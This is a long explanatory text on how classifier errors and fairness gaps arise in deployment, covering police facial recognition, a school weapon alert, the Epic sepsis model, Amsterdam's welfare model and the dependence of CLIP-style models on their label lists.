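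Police can discover a live camera's mistake quickly, because an officer can look at the person and ask for identification before deciding what to do. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife crime activist whom cameras in London wrongly identified, said that police detained him on the street for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. This was a real harm to an innocent man, and he took the Metropolitan Police to court. But Woodruff spent 11 hours in detention. In a retrospective case, police may first meet the suspect when they arrest her, months after the crime, when she may have trouble remembering where she was.

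This comparison doesn't prove that live scanning does less harm overall, because live scanning affects everyone who walks past, and nearly all of them are of no interest to the police. The American cases also include only known failures, while the Australian numbers cover a whole trial, so we can't use them to compare error rates.

Thresholds also affect how often live cameras raise false alarms, and for whom. ID Tech Wire describes an earlier National Physical Laboratory test of NEC's NeoFace software. At thresholds of 0.58 and below, Black people were significantly more likely to set off false alarms than white or Asian people. There was only one false positive at 0.62 and none at 0.64. The result at 0.64 shows that false positives are rare at that setting, but it provides no errors to compare between groups, so it doesn't support ID Tech Wire's conclusion that the highest setting eliminates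 the possibility of bias. Essex Police paused its live cameras after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

### Whose face do officers choose to scan?

British officers can also photograph someone with a smartphone and search for a match on the spot. South Wales Police scanned 257 adults and 14 children this way in 2025, according to figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained and the Guardian reported. Two of the children were under ten. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned but about 7% of the local population, so they were about four times as likely to be scanned as white people.

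Population may be the wrong comparison, because the police don't stop people at random. People from ethnic minorities made up 11% of arrests in the area, and measured against that share, the ratio falls to about 2.6 to one. That is still a large gap, although arrests partly reflect whom officers choose to stop. With only 271 scans, the exact ratio is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference between 11% and 24%.

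About one in ten of these scans was for a suspected missing person, and officers used the technology about once a fortnight to identify someone who had died. An arrest followed 48% of matches, and police took no further action after a third. South Wales Police acknowledged that the figures "raise concerns about disproportionality" and said it would keep reviewing its approach.

Unequal exposure multiplies any gap in the software's error rates. But multiplying the South Wales ratio by the laboratory's false positive rates would be wrong, because the force's phones use NeoFace and the December 2025 test examined Cognitec's software.

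Other forces are adopting facial recognition on phones. Merseyside Police had put the tool on 125 officers' phones in a pilot area, according to Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*. The force said officers use it only after exhausting other reasonable ways to identify someone. That rule reduces people's exposure to wrong matches if officers follow it equally for everyone.

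### What do the police gain?

One police argument for face matching is speed. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study which found that retrospective searches cut the time to identify someone from around 14 days to, typically, minutes. The factsheet also describes the case of Craig Walters, who attacked a woman after following her off a bus. Police searched for his face using CCTV pictures, including some from the bus, and arrested him within 48 hours. He was jailed for life in 2021. A missed match in a case like this could leave a violent man free to attack someone else, so c_FN in the expected-harm formula can be very large.

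The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that fixed live cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including arrests of suspects in rape and kidnap cases. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the year before, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but the fall in crime is weaker evidence that they reduce crime, because the announcement doesn't compare Croydon with similar areas that had no cameras.

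Correct matches can also burden people. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The software may have identified the other 79 correctly too, but police interrupted their day out and did not arrest them for a breach. Many people will think these stops were justified, though some of the 79 might disagree.

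A fair comparison would also include the mistakes police make without software. Witnesses misidentify strangers, and officers circulate pictures to colleagues who may recognise the wrong man. If face matching replaces some of those errors, its net harm is smaller than you would infer from counting its wrongful arrests. It could also add errors by bringing in suspects from far away whom no local witness or officer would have named. Choudhury, for example, had never been to the city where the burglary took place.

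### New software and a new watchdog

On 4 November 2026, a week before the inspectors reported, the British government announced plans to create an independent watchdog that can seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The government will also require independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. A specific law will limit police use to cases where officers believe that wanted people could be in an area. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the new body will take over the work of several existing ones.

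In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but asked who will judge whether a particular use works and is acceptable, and whether the new body will have enough resources. The answers matter for the threshold dispute because police chiefs changed the threshold and changed it back within about a month without telling the regulator.

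The government is also replacing the algorithm. In December 2025 it expected the new one to go into use in 2026, but it now says forces can adopt it from 2027. The November announcement describes the new algorithm as "without bias". The Home Office had earlier said, more carefully, that police can use it "at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". The old algorithm was also much less biased at a higher threshold, but forces abandoned that threshold because it produced too few leads. The new software may well find more people at a fair setting than the old one did. If it doesn't, forces will have the same reason to lower the threshold.

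Better software also can't correct an officer who thinks a match is proof. That requires training and some way of checking that officers investigate before they make an arrest.

### Can a human reviewer catch the mistake?

People recognise their friends easily, even in poor pictures, and this may make them too confident that they can match strangers. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested people on a police operator's task. Participants saw a face and had to decide whether the same person appeared in a list of similar faces that software had selected from a large passport database. They were wrong on more than half of the trials with adult faces. Passport officers who used the software in their daily work did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate, so training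 and selection can help.

The reviewer's task is hard because the software has already removed everyone who looks obviously different from the suspect. A better algorithm can make the task even harder, since the wrong faces it returns look more like the suspect.

Being told that two faces match can also sway a reviewer's judgment. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), Fysh and Bindemann showed people pairs of faces labelled as the same person or as different people. Most labels were right, as they would be with good software. When a label was wrong, people's accuracy fell. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin found a similar effect in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020). The labels changed how much similarity people required before calling two faces a match, but did not make them worse at telling similar pairs from dissimilar ones. The effect was the same whether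 people believed the label came from a computer or from another person.

This last result also matters for the second human check, because the investigating officer sees a face that the operator has already labeled a match. Suppose that 1,000 searches for absent people produce 55 lists of wrong faces, as they would at the laboratory's rate for Black people. If the operator wrongly confirms someone from a fifth of those lists, there are 11 innocent suspects. If the officer trusts the operator, all 11 remain suspects, but if the officer looks for independent evidence and clears 90% of them, about one does.

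Review may reduce the number of mistakes without reducing the gap between groups. At the laboratory's rate for white people, the same 1,000 searches produce 0.4 wrong lists, and the same operator confirms someone from 0.08 of them. The ratio between the groups is still nearly 140 to one. It could grow, because psychologists have repeatedly found that people are generally worse at telling apart faces of races other than their own.

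These experiments don't give an error rate for police. Participants had only the faces to go on, and their mistakes couldn't send anyone to prison, whereas a detective knows about the case and can make enquiries. Step 6 therefore probably catches many of the mistakes that step 5 lets through, which makes the inspectors' finding that some investigators skip those enquiries so worrying. A force could at least test its operators in their real work by slipping in searches with known answers, including some where the right person is absent, and counting how often they confirm the wrong face.

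### A cancelled alarm that still brought armed police

Even a correct review may fail to stop the response. In October 2025, a camera system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, raised an alert that a student holding a bag of crisps might be carrying a gun. The system, made by Omnilert, scans for weapons and does not identify faces, but it has similar steps, from an automatic flag to human review and then a response.

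The principal wrote to families that the district's safety staff had reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon. Unaware that they had cancelled it, she reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. Armed officers arrived, handcuffed the student and searched him. Omnilert said afterwards that the process had worked as intended.

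The claim is understandable from the company's point of view. Its software is supposed to flag anything that might be a gun and leave the decision to people. Missing a gun in a school could lead to many deaths, so the threshold rule favours a sensitive detector, as long as a false alarm takes only a few seconds of a reviewer's time. But at Kenwood, a false alarm led police to point guns at a teenager, and the outcome could have been worse.

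The reviewers correctly cancelled the alert, so a more accurate reviewer would not have helped. The alert had reached the principal before the review was over, and the cancellation did not stop her from acting on it. The school could have held the alert until someone had checked it, though this would have delayed the response to a real gun. Or it could have kept the early warning but prevented anyone from calling the police before seeing the reviewers' decision.

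## What happens to errors and fairness gaps when a product meets new people and places?

An error rate describes how a classifier performed on the people and conditions of one test. When the product moves to another hospital, city or year, its error rates can change even if the software stays the same. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use.

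### Three things that can change

For a model that screens photographs of the eye for disease, the input is the photograph and the true label is whether the eye is diseased.

| What changes | Usual name | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs | Covariate shift | The chance of disease, given the photograph | A clinic starts screening older people |
| The base rate | Label shift | What healthy and diseased eyes look like | A treatment campaign makes the disease rarer |
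| The link between input and truth | Concept shift | Sometimes the photographs themselves | Doctors adopt a stricter definition of the disease |

*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) defines covariate shift and label shift separately for each group of people. Within each group, covariate shift leaves P(truth | input) unchanged, and label shift leaves P(input | truth) unchanged.

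Label shift on its own doesn't change the false positive and false negative rates, because healthy and diseased eyes each look the way they did before. It does change precision, as in the clinic and airport examples. Covariate shift can change the error rates too. If healthy eyes are harder to read in old age, a clinic that starts screening more old people will have a higher false positive rate, even though the model hasn't changed. Under concept shift, the correct answer for the same photograph can change, so a prediction that used to be right can become wrong. Real changes often combine all three. An older population, for example, usually also has more disease, which adds label shift to covariate shift.

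### A new camera for one group

Suppose the model gives every person a score, and the scores of healthy people in two groups follow the same bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the model flags everyone who scores above 1.645, it wrongly flags 5% of the healthy people in each group. Then the clinic that serves the second group buys a new camera, which adds 0.5 to every score. The model now flags healthy people there whose old scores would have been above 1.145, so the second group's false alarm rate rises to 12.6% while the first group's stays at 5%.

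This changes the inputs and, less obviously, the link between score and disease. A score of 1.8 is now weaker evidence of disease, because more healthy people reach it. The change is easy to miss in the overall false positive rate, which rises only from 5% to about 5.8% if the second group makes up a tenth of all patients.

Subtracting 0.5 from every score that comes from the new camera works much better than raising the threshold to 2.145 for everyone, provided the camera adds the same amount for everyone. The higher threshold brings the second group's rate back to 5% but lowers the first group's to 1.6%, so a gap remains. If the first group's diseased members score 2 on average, with the same spread, the higher threshold also reduces the share of them that the model detects from 64% to 44%.

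### Bright rooms in Thai clinics

A Google model that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes, had trouble with the cameras used in clinics in Thailand. Google's researchers watched nurses use the system in 11 clinics there in 2018 and 2019. The developers had trained the model on good photographs and designed it to reject poor ones. Rejecting a photograph is a form of abstention, in which a classifier declines to answer and passes the case on.

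The system rejected about a fifth of the images. The nurses were busy, and many worked in rooms they couldn't darken, where pupils stay small and photographs come out dim. Rejecting an image is sensible when the alternative is guessing about a patient's sight, but patients with rejected images then had to see a specialist, often at another clinic on another day. Slow internet connections also delayed results that were meant to be immediate.

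A table of false positives and false negatives leaves out these harms. Suppose 1,000 people come for screening and 50 of them have the disease. The system rejects 200 people's photographs at random and classifies the other 800 perfectly, so both error rates are zero. About 190 healthy people must still make a second trip, to see a specialist. If 30% of the people sent to the specialist never go, about three of the ten diseased patients among them go untreated, and the service misses 6% of cases. A blackout curtain, or a specialist who looks at rejected photographs remotely, might help these patients more than a better model.

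### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and quick treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American seller of electronic health record software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 at three sites, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance.

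Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes this result. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and at the chosen threshold the model missed 1,709 of these, or 67%. It still raised alerts for 6,971 stays, or 18%, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. Doctors had often acted already, so the model caught only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

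Part of the drop from Epic's figures came from a different definition of sepsis rather than from new patients. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," he explained. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

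Comparing hospitals within one study avoids much of that problem. Patel and colleagues report AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine such hospitals. The two lowest figures came from the hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of patients, and the two highest from hospitals where it was below 5%. The AUC was probably lower where sepsis was common because those hospitals had many patients who were very ill for other reasons and hard to tell apart from patients with sepsis. A higher base rate doesn't lower the AUC by itself.

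The same hospital can also change within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35% as hospitals cancelled routine surgery, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The study didn't measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct, but even those gave nurses more work during a pandemic.

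### Did the second version travel better?

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital system can train on its own patients. The new version also uses a different definition of sepsis, the medical consensus known as Sepsis-3 (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. To compare the systems, the researchers found the score cutoff that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

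| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. On the same patients, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its precision from 7% to 14%. But a threshold chosen for one site still doesn't suit another. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. The model did better where more patients already had sepsis when they arrived. Wong and colleagues think sepsis that begins during a hospital stay is harder to predict.

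Workflow also matters here because the model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis before the hour was up and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the share of Michigan's cases that the model caught from 60% to about 42%, though an alert could hardly have come early for patients who were already septic on arrival.

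The definition of sepsis in this study also depends on doctors' orders for tests and antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to order them can therefore make the patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis, as the alert predicted. The recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. The study wasn't designed to find out whether fewer patients died.

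An Epic spokesperson told the health journalist Vaidya that the studies in the meta-analysis mostly cover first-generation models, which is a fair complaint. But more than 100 health organisations still used the first version in August 2025, when 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

### Fair in one state, unfair in the next

Census data make it easier to study fairness across places, because people everywhere answer the same questions. Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022), in *Context matters for fairness*, used American data from 2019 to predict whether a worker earned more than $50,000. They trained one simple model for each state and Puerto Rico, then applied each model to all the other places. They measured gaps in false positive and false negative rates between white and Black people, and between white people and everyone else.

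When used in other states, the state models typically had larger fairness gaps than a single model trained on the whole country. The researchers then trained the models to be fair by giving some examples more weight than others and penalising predictions that depended on race. The gaps shrank, but the state models still did worse than the national one, and their results still varied more from place to place. After this training, even the national model had unusually large gaps between white and Black people in six states, including Missouri, Indiana and Montana.

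Montana's gap may be due to chance, because its data contain only 20 Black people and one or two wrong predictions could create a large gap. Missouri's data contain about 2,200, so a small sample doesn't explain its gap. Small gaps can also be misleading. Puerto Rico's model had small gaps in false negative rates only because it labelled almost every high earner a low earner, whatever their race.

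Ghodsi and colleagues measured the distance between states' data and concluded that similar places give similar results. If so, a developer could predict trouble by checking how much two places resemble each other. But their summary table only weakly supports this conclusion. The fairness violation is 0.35 for North Carolina, the state closest to all the others; 0.17 for Idaho, which is in the middle; and 0.30 for Massachusetts, the furthest away. The distance also leaves out the outcome being predicted, so it can't detect a change in the link between a person's characteristics and their income.

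Time has similar effects. Chen and colleagues took models trained on 2014 data, used them in the same states in 2018, and found that a model could lose accuracy while its fairness gap grew.

### How far can a gap grow?

A developer who can't predict the shift might still be able to put an upper bound on the damage it could do. Chen and colleagues derive such bounds, mainly for the gap in flag rates (the difference between the shares of two groups that a classifier flags).

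Label shift is the simpler case. If a group has a base rate Q, a true positive rate TPR (the share of true cases that the classifier catches) and a false positive rate FPR, its flag rate is Q × TPR + (1 − Q) × FPR. Only Q changes. If it moves by at most B, the flag rate moves by at most B × |TPR − FPR|. In the worst case the two groups move in opposite directions, so:

new gap ≤ old gap + B₁ × |TPR₁ − FPR₁| + B₂ × |TPR₂ − FPR₂|

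Suppose a classifier flags both groups equally often, catches 80% of true cases and has a false positive rate of 10%. If each group's base rate could move by up to 10 percentage points, each flag rate could move by up to 7 points, and the gap between them could reach 14 points if they moved in opposite directions. If both base rates rise together, the gap may not grow.

The formula implies that a more accurate classifier can develop a larger gap between groups, because its flags match the true labels more closely. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and a guarantee of fairness. The larger gap is not necessarily unfair, since a good screening test should flag more people in a group where a disease has become more common.

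For covariate shift, let w be how many times as common an input is in the new place as in the old one. The change in a group's flag rate equals the covariance between w and the flag, which can't be larger than the product of their standard deviations. If β is the group's old flag rate, each group therefore adds at most this to the gap:

√(β × (1 − β) × variance of w)

Suppose half of a group's old photographs were dim, and 70% of its new ones are. Then w is 1.4 for dim photographs and 0.6 for bright ones, and its variance is 0.16. If the old flag rate was 20%, the bound limits the change in that rate to 16 points. But the rate can change by at most 8 points, half the bound, as it would if every flag fell on a dim photograph.

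To use either bound, a developer has to know the classifier's rates for each group, which kind of shift will occur and how large it could be. The last two are hard to know before launch. The shift caused by the new camera fits neither bound's assumptions. No group's base rate changed, so according to the label-shift bound the gap couldn't grow, yet the false positive rates moved 7.6 points apart. The two bounds also can't simply be added when both kinds of shift happen together.

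Chen and colleagues compared their bounds with census data on about 1.6 million people, grouped by sex. Differences between states looked more like covariate shift, and changes over four years looked more like label shift. For changes over time, the bound on flag rates was too high but of the right order of magnitude. Between states, it was useful only for some thresholds. A developer could use these bounds to spot a risky move, but not to certify that a product is fair in a new place.

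### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare check

Amsterdam's welfare office knew about these risks and tested its Smart Check model for bias before launch. The model scored applications for benefits on 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and earlier claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. Applications with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find a real problem in a higher share of them. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed the model with the city's cooperation.

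The developers trained Amsterdam's welfare model on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). More than half of those cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary use. If 50% of the training cases and 7% of real ones deserve investigation, Elkan's correction for a changed base rate turns a score of 0.56 into roughly a 9% chance that a case deserves investigation. The correction isn't strictly valid here, since caseworkers had already picked out the training cases as suspicious.

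The table gives results for the original model.

| | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Three of the four rows are worse for people without Dutch citizenship, but a flag on a non-Dutch applicant was more likely to be right. The city chose to equalise the second row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure divides by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did have problems. If the city had cut the figure for non-Dutch applicants to 13.7% and nothing else had changed, their false positive rate would still have been about 34%, against 26% for Dutch citizens.

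The city also ran the model on real applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. It wrongly flagged people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people of Western nationality, and men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted its training data. As an invented example, suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants made serious errors. If each Western error counts as 1.25 cases and each non-Western error as 0.83, both groups appear to have 50. Swapping the two weights for error-free applications keeps each group's total at 100. A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to treat facts that go with nationality as signs of a problem. In Amsterdam, reweighting nearly removed the gap by nationality,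 but it widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which nobody had been trying to fix.

In mid-2023 the city used the corrected model on live applications. An employee then checked its decisions, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch citizens more often than others. Investigations increased but were barely more likely to find a problem than before.

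The city gives a more favourable account on its research website, openresearch.amsterdam. It says the model seemed better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The pilot can't settle the disagreement because the model replaced the caseworkers' first check, leaving nothing to compare it with. Lighthouse Reports also had to rely on totals that the city calculated, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

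Nobody has established why the bias reversed. A higher threshold would have fixed the excess of flags, but it would not obviously have fixed the change in who received them. The weights suited applicants from earlier years, and the people who applied in 2023 may have been different. The pilot lasted only a few months, so chance may also have played a part.

In November 2023 the alderman in charge, Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council later agreed. An outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, had also recommended stopping it, partly because the city hadn't shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk. In March 2022 a council of benefit recipients and their advocates had objected more fundamentally that checking everyone this way was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, a problem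 that equal error rates wouldn't have fixed.

One argument against Amsterdam's decision to end the pilot is that it returned the work to caseworkers, who were also biased. If the city must be certain that a method doesn't discriminate, the old method fails too. But a city that can't show a new system is better has little reason to subject people to it, and Amsterdam at least found the problem while the system was still a pilot.

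### When the model underneath changes

Some classifiers depend on another model, and updating that model can disrupt them even if the users stay the same. For example, safety classifiers for chatbots often use a language model to turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. A small classifier then uses those numbers to decide whether the text is harmful. If developers update the language model, the same text can get different numbers.

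In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested how toxicity classifiers handle shifted inputs, using 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. They trained simple classifiers on embeddings from two language models, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, and then added noise to the embeddings. The classifiers still worked well with a little noise, but at a noise setting of 0.028 the AUC fell to about 0.50, no better than chance. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8. An operator who monitored only confidence would have seen a slightly less certain classifier and missed the failure.

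This happens because such a classifier measures confidence by an embedding's distance from the boundary between "toxic" and "safe". Random noise moves embeddings across the boundary, and they may end up far from it.

The experiment is weaker evidence about real updates. Sahoo and colleagues describe a noise setting of 0.02 as turning an embedding by about one degree, but their formula for random noise applies that amount to each of roughly 900 numbers, which would turn the embedding by about 30 degrees. They also acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings differently. Their advice to retest and retrain such a classifier with every update is still sensible, because a retest is a small burden compared with a safety filter that has stopped working.

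### Validate, recalibrate or retrain?

A hospital or company that takes a classifier somewhere new can test it there, adjust its scores or train it again.

| Remedy | What it requires | What it can fix | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local validation | Local cases with known answers | Nothing by itself, but it can stop a bad launch | Small groups give unreliable results |
| Recalibration | Fewer cases than retraining | Misleading scores and badly placed thresholds | It can't help a model that ranks people poorly |
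| Retraining | Many local cases with good labels | Poor ranking, and changes in the link between input and truth | It can learn local mistakes and create new gaps |

Local validation should come first, because its results determine which of the other two is worth trying. In the camera example, a test on 500 healthy people from the second group would produce about 63 false alarms where the clinic expected 25, which is hard to overlook. A test on 20 people, as in Montana, would produce two or three where the clinic expected one. Validation also needs recent cases. Amsterdam tested its corrected model on its own applicants, but not on applicants from 2023. Alert counts during the pandemic changed within three weeks, which is one reason to keep monitoring a product after launch.

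Recalibration is enough when a model still ranks people in roughly the right order. It can convert the new camera's scores to the old scale, and it can find the right threshold for Michigan or Emory. It couldn't have fixed the first Epic model at Michigan, which had an AUC of 0.63, because a lower threshold would have caught more sepsis only by adding a great many false alarms.

Retraining can do more, and the second Epic model's better results are encouraging. But those results don't show how much local training contributed, because Epic changed the algorithm and the definition of sepsis at the same time, and all four health systems had trained the model locally. Amsterdam's training data came from its own investigations, so its investigators' mistakes could also end up in the model.

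Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, left safety classifiers unchanged but added a small layer that estimates, from the classifier's internal state, whether each decision is wrong, and reverses those that probably are. Across three classifiers and two datasets, the layer caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe content that the original classifier had let through. With some combinations of classifier and dataset, it also blocked more harmless content, by up to 7 percentage points.

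The researchers then simulated 100 episodes in which a new kind of harmful request appeared in the traffic. Refitting only the small layer restored the earlier standard in 79 of them, within a fixed limit on labelled examples. The other 21 would have gone on to full retraining. Refitting that layer is therefore often enough, at least when the requests change and the model doesn't. The method needs access to the classifier's internal state, which a customer who rents it from another company may not have. It also relied on a language model to decide what counted as unsafe, which mostly agreed with human labels.

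A small clinic may never collect enough cases for any of this. It could use results from a similar clinic, but the census study suggests that similarity is an unreliable guide. A safer choice is to limit what a flag can trigger, for example by having a nurse recheck the patient before anyone starts treatment.

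## How can a classifier be tested when people can feed it anything?

Users can submit anything to a chatbot's safety filter, so no test set can cover everything it will receive. A clinic that screens for eye disease, by contrast, knows that every input will be a photograph of an eye. Many newer classifiers also let developers write any list of labels in ordinary words without retraining the model, whereas older models came with a fixed set. The range of inputs and the choice of labels need separate tests, because a model that handles strange inputs well with one list of labels may do badly with another.

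### Labels anyone can write

OpenAI released CLIP, an image model that works this way, in 2021. To build a classifier that tells dogs from sofas, a developer only has to type "dog" and "sofa". CLIP gives each label a score s for how well it matches the picture, and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

P(label j) = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The sum includes every label on the list, so a label's share depends on the other labels. Some label always ranks first, even if none fits.

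In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when the list of labels contains insults. They had CLIP classify 10,000 pictures of faces using 14 labels for race and gender, plus seven others: "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". CLIP gave 4.9% of the pictures an animal label. The table shows the results by race.

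| | Animal label | Crime label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

The two columns add up to almost the same rate for Black people (30.8%) and white people (30.4%), so an evaluator who looked only at the total would miss that Black people got the animal labels far more often.

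Young people were the most likely to get a crime or animal label, so the researchers added a "child" label. The share with a crime or animal label then fell from 35.0% to 4.3% among children aged 3 to 9 and from 29.5% to 14.7% among those aged 10 to 19. It barely changed among people in their twenties.

The formula shows how this can happen without any change to the model. Suppose that for a picture of a seven-year-old boy, exp(s) is 3 for "criminal", 2 for "white man" and 1 for all the other labels together. "Criminal" then has the largest share, 50%. If the developer adds "child" with a value of 14, the share for "criminal" drops to 15% and "child" gets 70%. But the ratio of "criminal" to "white man" is still three to two. The new label hides the association without removing it, so it may reappear with a teenager whom "child" doesn't describe well.

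A longer list can also make a classifier look much worse. OpenAI's researchers tested CLIP on 515 images from surveillance cameras, with at least six captions to choose from, and it picked the right one 91.8% of the time. When they added a caption that was nearly right, such as "parking lot with red car" when the car was white, accuracy fell to 51.1% and CLIP chose the new caption 40.7% of the time. Those figures add up to 91.8%, so CLIP probably still recognised the general scene about as often as before but often got the detail wrong. That may be good enough for a search tool, but not for a police officer looking for a red car.

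The results depend on the threshold as well as the list of labels. When the researchers gave CLIP a list of 300 occupations as possible labels for pictures of members of Congress, the top labels above a threshold of 4% included "lawmaker" and "legislator" for both sexes. At a threshold of 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI concluded from these tests that a model can be more accurate and have smaller performance gaps between groups without having smaller gaps in its impact. Their example is a company that cites better accuracy on an underrepresented group to justify using face recognition, then uses it in ways that mostly affect that group. If the company halves the group's error rate but scans the group's members three times as often, wrongful flags rise by half. The researchers therefore object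 to calling the more accurate model "better". A lower error rate does reduce harm if nothing else changes, but a developer who releases a general model can't promise that.

### Do current models depend less on their labels?

CLIP's results date from 2021, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the test with animal and crime labels on the image models of 2025 and 2026. Newer tests with other label sets show that results still depend on wording.

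In *Language as a Label* (Tang and Jacob, 2025), several image models sorted 285 pictures of people into sitting, standing, and walking or running. MetaCLIP 2 was right 68.8% of the time with short labels and 55.1% with more descriptive ones. A weaker model improved on the ambiguous cases when it got more description, so short labels don't always work best. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), which classified replies to misinformation on Reddit, found that richer labels helped only when their wording matched how people discussed the topic. The language of the labels also matters. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) audited four multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages and found that patterns of bias varied partly with whether a language has grammatical gender.

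Changing the input can also break a label set that worked before. *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (2026) tested CLIP on 11,299 smartphone pictures. On whole faces, one version of CLIP labelled 93.7% of women and 97.6% of men correctly. On crops that showed only the area around the eyes, it labelled 54.9% of women and 98.8% of men correctly. If masked faces behave like these crops, a developer who tested the labels only on portraits would have had no warning that the product would label nearly half of women as men when people wore masks.

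Several companies now offer decision models, which read a passage, a question and a list of answers and return one answer with a probability. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) tested Jev, one of these models, on tasks from 24 published papers and examined the 34 test sets on which it did worse than the original method. The causes included unwritten labelling conventions and answer lists that had 100 or more options or used codes instead of names. A developer can think a label such as "offensive" is self-explanatory when the people who labelled the test data used it in a specific sense.

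Writing the convention down does not reliably improve a model's agreement with human labels. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested seven model configurations on four datasets, giving them each dataset's own definition of hate speech. Among the six decision models, the definition changed between 2.8% and 28% of decisions. Agreement with the human labels improved significantly in eight of the 28 comparisons and worsened significantly in eight; the other 12 results were inconclusive. Some of the apparent losses may be cases where the model followed the definition and the human labellers hadn't.

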